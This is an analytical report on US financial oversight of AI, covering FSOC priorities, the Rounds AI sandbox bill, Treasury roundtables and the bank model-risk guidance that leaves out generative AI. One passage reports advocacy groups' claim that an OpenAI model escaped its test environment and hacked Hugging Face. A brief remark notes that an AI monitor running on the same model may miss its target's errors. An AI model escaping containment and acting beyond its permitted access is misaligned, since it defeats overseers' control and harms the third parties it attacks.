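The AI chapter changed along with the rest of the report. In 2024, the Council identified vulnerabilities in 14 areas, including commercial real estate, climate change and AI. Michael Hsu, then acting Comptroller of the Currency, welcomed recommendations on "both traditional and emerging risks" in remarks published by the OCC.

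Bessent saw the same range as a fault. The 2025 report therefore separates four priorities, which have their own recommendations, from ten other markets and types of institution, which it lists under "significant market developments to monitor".

The Council covers fourteen topics in total, as many as before. It has dropped climate change, moved third-party service providers into the cybersecurity chapter, and given household credit and bank regulation their own chapters. Most of the "white noise" that Bessent told Congress he was tuning out is still in the report, but the Council no longer calls it a vulnerability or attaches specific recommendations to it.

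The Council raised AI from one of fourteen vulnerabilities to one of four priorities, yet cut most of its explanation of how AI could go wrong.

### The case for putting growth first

The argument for focus is persuasive. The Council has a small staff, and a report that treats everything as a risk makes it hard to know what to do first. The broad approach had also failed at least once when it mattered, since regulators did not act on the Council's 2022 warning about interest rates. They might have acted if that warning had been one of only four.

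The argument about overregulation needs more evidence. In his letter, Bessent wrote that agencies usually assess the costs of each new rule in isolation and rarely consider how rules add up or interact. The report gives a good example from outside AI. After the 2008 crisis, regulators made the largest banks hold as much capital against US government debt, which is relatively safe, as against risky assets. This gave banks a reason to trade less government debt, which weakened a market the whole financial system depends on. Regulators relaxed the rule in November 2025.

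The AI chapter does not name any rule that has stopped a bank from using AI. The Council sensibly planned to ask firms for examples in 2026, but that means Bessent asked agencies to remove obstacles before the Council had shown that any existed.

The savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, an example Labonte uses in the Congressional Research Service's paper on growth and stability, gives some support to both sides. Bad regulation helped start the crisis, because federal caps on interest rates, combined with high inflation, had weakened the banks and thrifts that took people's savings. Deregulation then let the weakened firms take excessive risks, which increased the losses.

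### The case against it

Critics worry that the Council will miss the risks that growth creates because its job includes promoting growth. The day before the December vote, Elizabeth Warren wrote to Bessent that the Council was meeting less often than ever and "actively sabotaging its own authorities", according to an AFP report in the Malay Mail (2025). She called this especially dangerous because systemic risk seemed to be rising. In their January letter, the Senate Democrats called the Council of 2025 "a coordination hub for President Trump's Wall Street deregulation agenda".

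Basil (2026), in *Financial Stability Oversight Council Policies Will Harm the Economy and Financial System*, makes a more detailed argument on behalf of Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger oversight of finance. Basil distinguishes durable growth from "bubble growth", which mainly benefits the financial industry and the wealthy until it collapses. As evidence, Basil notes that bank loans to other financial firms, including hedge funds, grew by over 50 percent in 2025, while other bank lending did not grow. In March 2020, hedge funds that had bought government debt with borrowed money had to sell huge amounts of it, and the Federal Reserve stepped in to calm the market.

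Basil also goes too far in accusing Bessent of claiming that financial regulation always harms growth. The report credits many of the reforms after 2008 with making banks more resilient, and Bessent objects to excessive regulation. But Basil's distinction between kinds of growth is a good one, and it applies to AI, which Basil doesn't mention. Labonte notes that growth was higher for several years before the bubbles burst in 1929, 2001 and 2008. A Council that takes growth as a sign of stability would have been most reassured shortly before each crash.

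Labonte also cautions, in a point that complicates the critics' case, that policymakers find bubbles hard to recognize while they are happening and that trying to stop one can do as much damage as letting it burst. These difficulties justify care about intervening, but they don't justify collecting less information.

On 20 November 2025, 22 House Democrats urged the Council to set up a group of experts to study how a sudden fall in the value of AI companies and infrastructure would affect the financial system (Office of Rep. Foster (2025)). They asked for a briefing within 90 days and, if possible, findings in the annual report. The Council approved the report three weeks later, which was hardly enough time for a study. The chapter touches on their question only in the clause where the Council asks firms to watch their exposure to AI companies.

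The administration's answer is that the new focus on growth will not displace the Council's assessment of the financial system or diminish its monitoring, as Paul Atkins, the chairman of the SEC, told the December meeting. The best evidence for this is in the minutes of the closed session. Christina Skinner, the Treasury official who runs the Council's staff work, said the working group would look at possible mismatches between investment in AI and its adoption, at market integrity and jobs, and at AI's dependence on credit, energy and supply chains. Her list is close to what the House Democrats wanted and more specific than anything in section 3.4.

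The published instructions still require more work on AI's uses and on troublesome rules than on its risks. The working group has to identify uses of AI and help firms identify troublesome rules, and both tasks should produce a list that people can ask to see. It only has to monitor risks, so it could do very little and still claim to have done its job. The investigation of AI debt that Senate Democrats requested in January would have gone further, because the Office of Financial Research would have compelled firms to provide data. In June 2026, a press release from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) complained that the Treasury had not confirmed that it would go ahead with the investigation, and backed a bill that would require the Treasury to collect the data.

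## The proposal to let banks test AI under relaxed rules

Bessent called an AI sandbox a "very interesting option" when Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked him about it. Rounds had proposed the sandbox six months earlier in the *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2025), or S. 2528, which he introduced on 29 July 2025. His co-sponsors were the Republican Thom Tillis of North Carolina and the Democrats Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Andy Kim of New Jersey. Akin's *Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill to Promote AI in Financial Services* (2025) lists the sponsors of the House version, H.R. 4801, as the Republicans French Hill and Bryan Steil and the Democrats Ritchie Torres and Josh Gottheimer.

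Rounds had introduced an earlier version in 2024. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *U.S. Senator Rounds Introduces Legislation Aimed at Fostering AI Innovation* (2024) noted that some states already had sandboxes.

Six days before Rounds introduced S. 2528, the White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 also recommended that regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration and the SEC help set up sandboxes where researchers, start-ups and established companies could quickly deploy and test AI. In return, participants would share their data and results openly, which Rounds's bill does not require.

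Rounds's bill covers only finance and is separate from the SANDBOX Act, which the Center for American Progress criticized as a mechanism for broad federal deregulation in *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (2026).

### How a test would work

Suppose a community bank has software that flags about 400 payments a week as possible fraud. Two employees check them, and most are false alarms. The bank wants a language model to read each alert alongside the customer's recent payments, rank the alerts by urgency and close the least suspicious ones without human review.

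The bank would apply to the "AI Innovation Lab" at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), because it has a national charter. Seven agencies, including the OCC, would each have to set up such a lab or give the job to an existing office. The others are the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the SEC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the National Credit Union Administration and the Federal Housing Finance Agency. Any firm that one of the seven regulates could apply, alone or with other firms. The company that built the model could apply by itself only if one of the seven regulated it.

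Next, the bank has to name the rule it wants the agency to waive or modify. The rule must be a regulation written by an agency, not a statute passed by Congress. No rule stops the bank from using a model to rank alerts, but the bank worries about the alerts the model closes. The OCC requires national banks to report many suspected crimes, normally within 30 days of detecting them, and the bank could miss that deadline if the model wrongly closes an alert. The bank therefore asks the OCC to count the 30 days from when an employee first looks at the alert.

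Even if the OCC agrees, the bank would probably still have to follow a very similar reporting rule from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which is not one of the seven agencies. If the second rule had come from one of the other six, the bank could have asked both agencies to approve the test jointly.

The application itself is long. The table shows what the bill requires and what this bank might write.

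| The application must include | The bank's answer |
|---|---|
| A description of the project | A model that ranks fraud alerts and closes the least suspicious |
| The rule to change and another way to comply with it | Count the 30 days from human review, and recheck a random 5% of closed alerts every week |
| Why this alternative is essential to the bank's operation, and how the bank will manage the risks | Two employees cannot keep up, and either can switch off automatic closing |
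| How the project serves the public interest, improves access to a financial product or protects customers | Staff get to real fraud sooner |
| How it improves efficiency, innovation, security or compliance | Staff spend fewer hours on false alarms |
| Why it poses no systemic or national security risk and fits the aims of money-laundering law | The bank is small and the model cannot move money |
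| An end date, and limits on size, scope and growth | 18 months, at most 500 alerts a week |
| A business plan and an estimate of the economic impact | Costs, savings and expected fraud losses |

The third item may be the hardest, because a bank that has managed without the model until now can't easily call the alternative "essential". If the OCC took that word literally, it could turn down most applications.

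Otherwise the standard is fairly low. The OCC must approve the project if the bank shows that it is "more likely than not" to meet the requirements, although the OCC can add conditions. Read literally, this standard also applies to systemic risk, so a bank could pass by showing a 60% chance that its project poses no such risk. Regulators usually worry about disasters with far less than a 40% chance of happening.

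If the bank applies on 1 March, the OCC has 120 days to answer, until 29 June. It can extend that deadline by another 120 days, to 27 October. If it hasn't decided by then, the application counts as approved and the test can begin. The bill does not specify the terms of a test that starts this way, but presumably the bank's own proposal would apply. It also does not specify what happens if the OCC misses the June deadline without extending it.

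If the OCC rejects an application, it must give its reasons in writing and cannot take enforcement action related to the proposed project for the next 30 days. The bank can amend and resubmit its application, but it can resubmit no more than two substantially similar applications.

During an approved test, the OCC could enforce the reporting rule only as the bank's plan sets out. It could still act against fraud and against unsafe or unsound practices. The bill sets a minimum test length of one year and no maximum, although Rounds described the sandbox to Bessent as "time-limited". The agencies would also have to write procedures for extending tests.

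Under the bill, the OCC could ask a federal court to stop a test that poses an immediate danger to consumers or investors, or a risk to financial markets, the deposit insurance fund, money-laundering controls or national security. The bill does not explicitly let the OCC cancel a test itself. But the OCC would probably have quicker options than going to court, because it keeps its usual powers over unsafe banking and could reserve the right to suspend a test as a condition of approving it.

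### Inside the crypto bill

S. 2528 was still in the Senate Banking Committee in September 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2528 (119th) Legislative Design*, but Rounds had also proposed the AI labs as an amendment to the Clarity Act, a bill to regulate cryptocurrency markets. The committee approved that bill in May 2026 by 15 votes to 9 (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Releases Updated Clarity Act Text*), and Citizen Portal reported that it had adopted Rounds's amendment by the same margin. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text* (2026) lists the labs among the additions in the Senate Republicans' text of 22 July.

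Section 10509 of that version of the *Clarity Act* keeps most of Rounds's procedure. It drops the SEC, one of the two regulators the AI Action Plan suggested, leaving six agencies. It also covers a financial "activity" as well as a product or service. This helps the Nebraska bank because a fraud filter that customers never see is arguably neither a product nor a service. The section lets an agency request more information before the deadline but does not expressly pause the deadline when it does.

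Firms could not apply until a year after the law takes effect. Every test must last at least a year, so none could finish before the agencies' first annual reports to Congress are due, two years after enactment.

Senate Republicans released another revision, 630 pages long, on 10 September (The Block, *Senate Republicans unveil revised crypto bill ahead of key Clarity Act vote*, 2026). Five days later, a motion to take up the bill failed 49–50 (EconoTimes, *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules*, 2026), with Democrats and a handful of Republicans opposed (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*, 2026). The Clarity Act is mostly about crypto, so the vote is weak evidence of what senators think of AI labs.

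*Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (Daodu, 2026) considered the bill's chances in mid-November, when the Senate had still not passed it. Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so Rounds and Hill would then have to reintroduce theirs.

### Would customers lose protection?

On 31 July 2026, Americans for Financial Reform (2026) and 77 other organizations, including the American Civil Liberties Union and Consumer Reports, wrote to Senate leaders to oppose the labs. They accept that AI could cut costs and prevent fraud, and *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (PYMNTS, 2026) notes that they do not reject AI innovation outright. Their best argument is that banks and other financial firms already use AI for customer service, lending, trading and risk management without special exemptions. The Nebraska bank, for example,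 could already have its model rank alerts if an employee still closed them.

In an example close to the bank's project, they warn that automated fraud detection could freeze or close innocent people's accounts, and that customers would have little chance of redress if the bank had a waiver.

The groups overstate what the bill allows, though. They write that almost any company using AI could ask for "full waivers" of civil rights, consumer and investor protection laws, but an agency could waive only regulations. The Justice Department also enforces fair lending law, and the bill would not require it to refrain from enforcement. Still, regulations often contain the details that make a law enforceable. If a regulator waived a rule on which records a lender must keep, discrimination would remain illegal but be harder to prove.

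Nine civil rights, housing and consumer organizations sent another letter the day before the Senate vote, describing four scenarios they called legal under section 10509 (Common Cause and others, 2026). In one, a lender gets permission not to collect data on the race of mortgage applicants, which would make its lending hard to check. This is a reasonable worry, because regulations set much of what lenders report. In another, a lender escapes enforcement despite evidence that it unlawfully refused Black applicants who were as creditworthy as white ones. This claim is overstated, because Congress banned such discrimination by statute and a waiver would not repeal that statute.

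They also object that agency heads could favor some firms over their competitors, and that the annual reports to Congress could not name the firms taking part. The second problem seems to me to be a design flaw, and it is easy to fix.

The AI Action Plan called for open sharing of data and results, but these reports would contain only combined findings, so outsiders could not trace a harmful result to a particular bank or model.

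Common Cause and the other groups add that AI models have recently broken out of their test environments. In July 2026, for example, an OpenAI model escaped and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The groups conclude that nobody can safely test AI where regulators have suspended the rules. But those models escaped from technical sandboxes, which are meant to isolate a model from the outside world, while Rounds's sandbox is a legal arrangement for products that may deal with real customers. The incidents matter a lot for an AI agent that can send payments, but much less for a model that can only sort alerts.

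Supporters made their case mostly in the summer of 2025, a year before these letters. Rounds argued that firms could experiment safely and regulators could learn from the results if agencies did not apply "outdated rules that don't fit today's technology" to the tests (Mintz, *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill Reintroduced to Promote AI in Financial Institutions*, 2025). Torres told the House Financial Services Committee that the labs would give regulators a safe and structured way to engage with new technology. The American Fintech Council (2025), which represents financial technology companies and banks, also backed the bill and stressed that regulators would supervise the labs.

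The Nebraska bank's problem gives Rounds some support. A deadline that runs from when a bank "detects" a crime is hard to apply if a model picked up the warning signs but no employee did. The OCC could use a test to learn how to rewrite the rule, but it could also clarify the rule for every bank at once without exempting anyone.

### Approval by default

Neither letter mentions automatic approval, perhaps the most unusual part of the bill. However, *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act*, a summary on the bill-tracking site congress.wiki, warns that a missed deadline could let risky projects go ahead without adequate review.

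The deadline has a sensible purpose, since a small bank cannot keep a project and its staff waiting for years, and an agency could otherwise block a proposal it dislikes by never replying. An agency can avoid automatic approval by sending a written refusal, so a competent lab should rarely approve a proposal by accident.

A lab could receive more applications than it can read, because language models have made long business plans easy to write and the bill provides no money for extra staff. A lab short of time might refuse good projects or approve bad ones just to meet the deadline. Congress could reverse the default, so that an application is refused if the lab doesn't answer in time. It could also require the agency to explain each missed deadline to Congress, which would still give applicants some protection against delay.

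### What a small test can miss

The limits on size and growth protect customers but also restrict what regulators can learn about financial stability. Suppose the Nebraska bank's model wrongly closes alerts about a new kind of scam, and the bank loses $200,000 before it finds the mistake in its weekly check. The test has worked well, because the loss was small and the bank can fix the model.

If 2,000 banks use the same model, criminals who discover a flaw in it can exploit all of them on the same day, and the banks may all tighten their fraud filters at once and block many legitimate payments. A test at one bank can reveal the flaw, but not how customers, criminals and other banks would react if every bank used the model. A test of one fund's trading model would miss herding for the same reason.

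Under the bill, each applicant must explain why its own project poses no systemic risk, but nobody has to assess the projects' combined risk. Fifty banks could each truthfully describe their tests as small while all relying on the same AI supplier. The Council would be the natural body to look for such shared dependence, but the bill gives it no role. Its members could still share what they learn from their labs, and a joint application from many banks would reveal more than a single test.

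Americans for Financial Reform and its co-signers raise the related concern that banks might use AI risk models that understate the banks' risks. A one-year test may not catch this either, because a model that underestimates losses in a recession can look accurate in a year without one.

### Evidence from earlier sandboxes

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened its sandbox in 2016. It lets firms test products on real customers for a limited time, usually about six months, with safeguards. In its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), the FCA counted 146 applications in the first year. It accepted 50, and 41 of those firms ran tests. About 90% of the firms that completed tests in the first group were moving towards a wider launch.

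In *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (Bank for International Settlements, 2020), Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues found that firms in the same sandbox raised about 15% more capital after entering, compared with firms that had not entered. They attributed this partly to investors knowing more about the firms and partly to lower regulatory costs or uncertainty.

This is decent evidence that a sandbox helps young firms launch products and find investors, but it does not show whether customers were better off or the financial system was safer. It also predates today's language models, and an established bank that wants to change its fraud controls does not need a sandbox to attract investors.

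In 2025 the FCA started AI Live Testing, which supports firms as they try out AI in real markets under existing rules. If the scheme succeeds, it will be evidence for Rounds's view that regulators learn from tests, but also for his critics' view that they can learn without waiving any rules.

The closest American precedent is a test of AI in lending. In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told Upstart, an online lender, that it did not intend to take enforcement action over how a fair lending law applied to Upstart's credit model, which used education and employment data as well as credit history. In return, Upstart shared information about its results. In August 2019 the Bureau reported, based on figures from Upstart, that the model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model would have, at average interest rates 16% lower. It also reported finding no differences by race,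 sex or age that called for further analysis.

The arrangement ended in 2022 at Upstart's request, because the company wanted to change its model without waiting for the Bureau's review. The Nebraska bank would probably have the same problem sooner, since AI suppliers now release new models every few months and its test would have to last at least a year. Rounds's bill leaves each agency to write the procedures for changing a test already under way. If those procedures are slow, the bank could spend much of the year testing a model its supplier has already replaced.

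## The Council's AI working group and the rules banks want changed

While the sandbox bill was pending in the Senate, the Council worked on the one new AI task in its 2025 report, which was to use its AI working group. The discussions with firms are the easiest part of this work for outsiders to follow, because the Treasury published a short readout of each of its four roundtables between March and May 2026.

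At the first two roundtables, participants said that the usual ways of checking a bank's models do not suit generative AI. Those methods come from guidance on model risk that bank regulators first issued in 2011. The regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April, halfway through the roundtable series, and excluded generative AI from the new version.

### Four roundtables

Bessent announced plans for the AI Innovation Series at the Council's December 2025 meeting, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series*. The Council ran the series with the Treasury's AI Transformation Office. In the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Launches the Artificial Intelligence (AI) Innovation Series*, Bessent described a shift towards regulation that "recognizes failure to adopt productivity-enhancing technology as its own risk". The Treasury took this position before the roundtables had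 produced any findings.

The participants were senior people from banks, asset managers, insurers, technology firms, regulators and financial market utilities (the companies that run payment and clearing systems). The readouts do not name the firms or mention any consumer groups.

| Roundtable | Keynote | What participants reported | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March: strategy and governance | Paul Atkins, SEC chairman | Firms are moving AI from experiments into daily use | Updated expectations for models and vendors; examiners who encourage innovation |
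| 7 April: value and efficiency | None listed | Customers are quickly taking up AI agents for shopping; generative AI is hard to validate | Standards for dealings between AI agents; a place to share data and test tools in simulated markets |
| 27 April: cybersecurity and risk management | Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision | Vendors may add AI to their products without telling the bank | Consistent rules for reporting incidents; a common vocabulary for AI agents |
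| 19 May: financial stability and economic security | Jonathan Gould, Comptroller of the Currency | AI has not yet had a material effect on unemployment | Expectations no stricter for AI than for people; credit for using AI to reduce risk |

In the first readout in the U.S. Treasury's *AI Innovation Series* (2026), participants said that criminals adopt new AI tools quickly, so a bank that is slow to use AI against hacking and fraud falls behind, and this failure "can itself be a financial stability risk". This is the argument the Treasury has repeated most since. Participants also wanted examiners to encourage innovation and not merely accept it. I think that request goes too far, because an examiner who has urged a bank to adopt a tool will find it awkward to report later that the tool is unsafe.

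On 7 April, according to the U.S. Treasury, the participants saw the most valuable uses in investment advice, back-office work and risk management, including reports of suspected money laundering and memos on companies' creditworthiness. They had trouble validating generative AI and keeping a human in the loop when an AI agent acts by itself. Some firms have responded with risk limits, scenario analysis and real-time monitoring, and use AI agents for some of this work. An AI agent can check far more output than a person can, but if it runs on the same language model as the system it checks, it may well miss that system's mistakes.

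The point about vendors from 27 April matters for every bank that buys its software. A bank may test a vendor's product thoroughly, and the vendor may then add a language model in the next update. Firms told the U.S. Treasury that they also struggle with "fourth- and fifth-party" risk, which comes from the vendor's suppliers and those suppliers' own suppliers. They suggested industry standards and certification so that thousands of banks would not each have to investigate the same supply chain.

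The final roundtable was about financial stability, but according to the U.S. Treasury's readout, participants mostly discussed growth, jobs and geopolitics. They expected AI to raise productivity and bring office work back to the United States. They also discussed chokepoints in energy and computer hardware. The readout does not mention herding or the money that banks and investors have put into AI companies. None of the four readouts covers AI's dependence on credit, although Christina Skinner, who runs the Council's staff work, had put it on the working group's list in December.

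Some participants wanted more time to report activity that they discover while developing language models. The Nebraska bank in the sandbox example had almost the same problem with its 30-day deadline. The request for more time is one of the few in the readouts that an agency could turn directly into an amendment. Most of the others are for regulation that is "principles-based", "technology-neutral" and "flexible", which hardly anyone would oppose. The Treasury attributes requests to "some", "several" or "many" participants, so readers can't tell how many supported each one.

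### A letter from the fund industry

On 11 June, three weeks after the last roundtable, the main trade association for mutual funds and other asset managers wrote to Skinner and to Paras Malik, the Treasury's chief AI officer. In the Investment Company Institute's *Considerations for FSOC on Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability*, it made five requests:

1. Go through the uses of AI one by one and assess whether existing laws cover them, starting with how agencies could enforce those laws better.
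2. Base any new policy on risk, fit it to the financial sector and keep it neutral between technologies.
3. Set up a permanent forum on AI and cyber resilience where firms and regulators share information on threats and run exercises.
4. Prepare for quantum computers that could break today's encryption.
5. Draw up a plan for agencies to use the same definitions of AI and avoid conflicting requirements.

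The first request is surprising from an industry group. Bessent had asked agencies to look for rules to eliminate, but the Institute wanted them to assess how well they could enforce existing rules before looking for gaps. It also warned that reliance on a few technology providers could let a weakness spread across connected institutions, a risk the Council described in 2024 and mostly dropped in 2025.

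The Institute thought that either "under-adoption or insufficient oversight" would make the United States less competitive. In its public statements on the series, the Treasury focuses on under-adoption.

### What the Council decided

The Council discussed AI at several meetings in 2026 but announced no decision about it. On 25 March, Treasury staff briefed members on the effects of rising investment in AI and on developments in private credit, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on March 25, 2026* (2026). The briefing covered AI's finances, which are not mentioned in the roundtable readouts.

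The fullest discussion seems to have been on 15 July. Staff presented the working group's work, reported on the roundtables, and covered AI's effects on labor and capital markets in their quarterly review of the financial system. This was all in closed session, and the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026) includes no findings. The only vote it records approved the minutes of the previous meeting.

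The Council's agenda for 29 September included a working group on household finances but not the AI working group. Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring* (2026) lists two votes, on the budget and the minutes. The quarterly review included technology, and three bank regulators described their efforts to simplify supervision.

In July, staff had also presented plans for the Council's 2026 annual report, which had not appeared by early December 2026. The Council approved the previous report on 11 December, so this one isn't late, but its absence means that the working group's first year has produced no published findings or recommendations. When the series ended, the Treasury promised only that the discussions "will inform" its own and the Council's later work (*Treasury Concludes the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series*).

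The agencies that supervise banks did make decisions. In the same months they changed how banks should check their models.

### How a bank checks a model

Banks use models to price loans, estimate losses in a recession and flag suspicious payments. The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on model risk in April 2011, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. The April 2026 version keeps the same basic steps, which the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* sets out.

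Model developers first write down what the model is for, then choose data and methods to suit that purpose. They then test the result, for example on cases they did not use to build the model or on cases from a later period.

**Validation** then checks whether the model works and where it stops working, normally before the bank first uses it. One part reviews the design, including the choice of data and the assumptions. The other, outcomes analysis, compares the model's outputs with what later happened.

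**Effective challenge** is the regulators' term for criticism of a model by people with enough expertise to find its faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. A junior analyst who finds a serious flaw but cannot delay the launch does not provide effective challenge.

Customers, markets and criminals change, so the bank monitors whether the model still performs as expected. If it doesn't, the bank adjusts or rebuilds it.

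Banks should do the same with models they buy. The agencies accept that a vendor may keep its code, data and methods secret, but a bank should still learn roughly how the product works and track its results.

### What a validator looks for

Suppose a bank builds a conventional statistical model to find fraud among 1,000,000 payments a month, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The developers report that it catches 95% of the frauds and wrongly flags only 2% of the honest payments. The validator converts these rates into numbers of payments.

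| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 19,980 | 20,930 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 979,020 | 979,070 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The model raises 20,930 alerts, but only 950 of them, about one in 22, are fraud. Legitimate payments are so much more common than fraudulent ones that wrongly flagging 2% of them produces most of the alerts. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because the model classifies about 98% of payments correctly, while a model that never flagged anything would classify about 99.9% correctly.

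If the bank freezes every payment the model flags, it will block 19,980 honest payments each month. If employees review the alerts first, at five minutes each, the work will take about 1,744 hours a month, enough to occupy roughly eleven full-time employees. The validator would want to know whether the bank has enough staff to do this.

Next, the validator asks how the developers arrived at the 95%. If they tested the model on only 100 known frauds and it caught 95, the true rate could plausibly be from 89% to 98%. If the test frauds came from the same months as the training data, the model may do well on the test but still miss newer scams.

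The frauds that the model misses are harder to study because there are only 50 among 979,070 unflagged payments, or about one in 19,600. A validator who checked a random sample of 1,000 would almost certainly find none. The bank has to wait for customers to complain, and some never will, so the real catch rate is probably lower than the reported one.

Effective challenge matters when the validator recommends a change. A stricter threshold might halve the false alarms to 9,990 but lower the catch rate to 90%, letting 100 frauds a month through instead of 50. The head of payments may care more about reducing complaints, and the head of fraud prevention about reducing losses. The validator must be able to stop the launch until that disagreement is settled, but does not have to settle it.

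After the launch, the bank has to monitor its catch rate. If criminals change their methods and the rate falls to 80%, the bank will miss 200 frauds a month, four times as many as before. But the number of alerts will fall only from 20,930 to 20,780, a drop of less than 1% that nobody watching the workload would notice.

### Why generative AI fits badly

Now suppose the bank replaces this model with a language model from an outside vendor. The new tool reads each payment alongside the customer's recent messages, decides whether to flag it, and writes a short explanation for the employee who reviews the alert.

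The first difficulty is that the outputs can change. A conventional model always gives the same payment the same score, but a language model may not. If its output changed for 1% of payments between runs, that would be 10,000 payments a month. The bank can make the model less random, but it has less control over the vendor, which may update the model after the validator has finished.

Large language models are also more opaque than older vendor models. A bank can usually learn roughly which factors affect a credit score and whether they raise or lower it. The maker of a large language model may not disclose its training data and cannot fully explain a particular answer. The validator therefore has to rely on testing the model's outputs.

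Outcome tests still work quite well for the decision to flag a payment, because the payment either was fraudulent or wasn't, and the validator can fill in the same table as before. The written explanation is harder to test because it has no single correct answer. Two experienced investigators might summarize the same case in different words, stress different facts and both do a good job. A validator can check whether each fact is true and whether anything important is missing, but reviewers will disagree about what is important. A fluent explanation with one invented detail could also do more harm than a score alone if it persuades the employee to close a case of real fraud.

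Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who had led its bank supervision until early 2025, said in his Singapore speech *AI and Central Banking* that financial decisions based on generative AI must be "well controlled, numerically and legally precise, explainable, and replicable" (Barr, 2025). He added that AI developers still struggled with all of these to some extent. AI has improved a great deal in the year since, especially in precision, but better models do not automatically produce replicable results or make vendors more open.

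Bankers can fairly reply that human analysts' decisions are not replicable either, and that their explanations of those decisions are often unreliable. Banks manage this with training, spot checks and second signatures, and participants in the May roundtable asked that AI not be held to a stricter standard than people. But the same blind spot affects all 1,000,000 payments when a model has it, rather than the cases on one analyst's desk, which seems to me a good reason to check the model more strictly.

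### The new guidance leaves it out

Banks had wanted clearer guidance for some time. *Agencies Seek Information on Banks' Use of AI, Machine Learning* (ABA Banking Journal, 2021) reported that regulators were asking banks about their use of AI as early as March 2021. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) told the White House science office that regulators should clarify how their guidance on models and vendors applied to AI. The association also wanted agencies to teach their own staff more about the technology, to "alleviate ungrounded concerns".

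The 2011 guidance had become more burdensome in practice than its text required. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), banks spent heavily on regular validation cycles and documentation, and industry and OCC feedback indicated that the guidance was being applied too rigidly, especially at community banks. In 2025 the OCC told community banks they did not have to validate their models every year. *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* notes that the OCC called this the first step in a broader review. The review was therefore under way well before the Council's first roundtable, so little of the result can be credited to the roundtable series.

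On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. The new text is shorter and gives banks more discretion. Several of the changes matter for AI:

- The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks come into it mainly if they rely heavily on complex models or have unusual lines of business.
- A bank that does not follow it will not receive supervisory criticism for that alone. Regulators can still act if poor control of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices.
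- Validation can follow first use when the business need is urgent, provided the bank takes extra care, for example by limiting how it uses the model.
- The quality of validation depends on how rigorous it is and not on where the validators sit in the organization.
- Generative AI and AI agents are out of scope, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

The last item is in a footnote, which adds that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance does not cover. The guidance still covers older kinds of machine learning. Oddly, this means it applies to a bank's conventional fraud model but not to a replacement language model that does the same job and is harder to check.

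The agencies' definition of a model also suggests that the guidance leaves out generative AI. It covers methods that turn data into "quantitative estimates", and a credit memo is not one. It makes some sense not to apply guidance written for statistics to software that writes text. But participants at the March roundtable had asked for modernization "particularly around model validation for generative AI use", and the agencies left that out when they modernized nearly everything else six weeks later.

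*American Banker* published two readings of the decision. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers must now work out the hardest questions about AI for themselves. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* is more favorable, arguing that no fixed framework could keep up with the technology and that banks' other legal duties still apply. It also contrasts the old guidance, which was meant to reduce the risk of using bad models, with the new guidance, which "recognizes the risk of not using models".

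The favorable reading would be stronger if the agencies had followed up quickly. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), they promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and AI agents, "in the near future". The request was still only planned on 9 July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and there is no public sign that the agencies have issued it since. Once they issue it, they would still have to read the replies before drafting anything.

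### Examiners move first

Examiners started asking banks about AI without waiting for new guidance. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that by June 2026 they were doing so in routine examinations. In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers that state examiners may use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argued that examiners already had some of the tools they needed. By October, regulators' efforts to contain AI risks were growing, according to six people familiar with them cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

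The OCC went furthest. On 4 November it issued a framework to help its examiners assess generative AI and AI agents, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title follows a recent executive order that replaces the government's term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new term includes ordinary chatbots and does not mean that the AI is smarter than people.

The framework has sixteen components, covering subjects such as testing, vendors, data, cybersecurity and human oversight. Its main principle, in OCC (2026), is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure increase, with less weight on how sophisticated the AI is. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions might be riskier than an advanced model that only helps employees draft documents. This is a sensible way to sort uses of AI, and it gives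 examiners a distinction that was missing from the Council's 2025 chapter.

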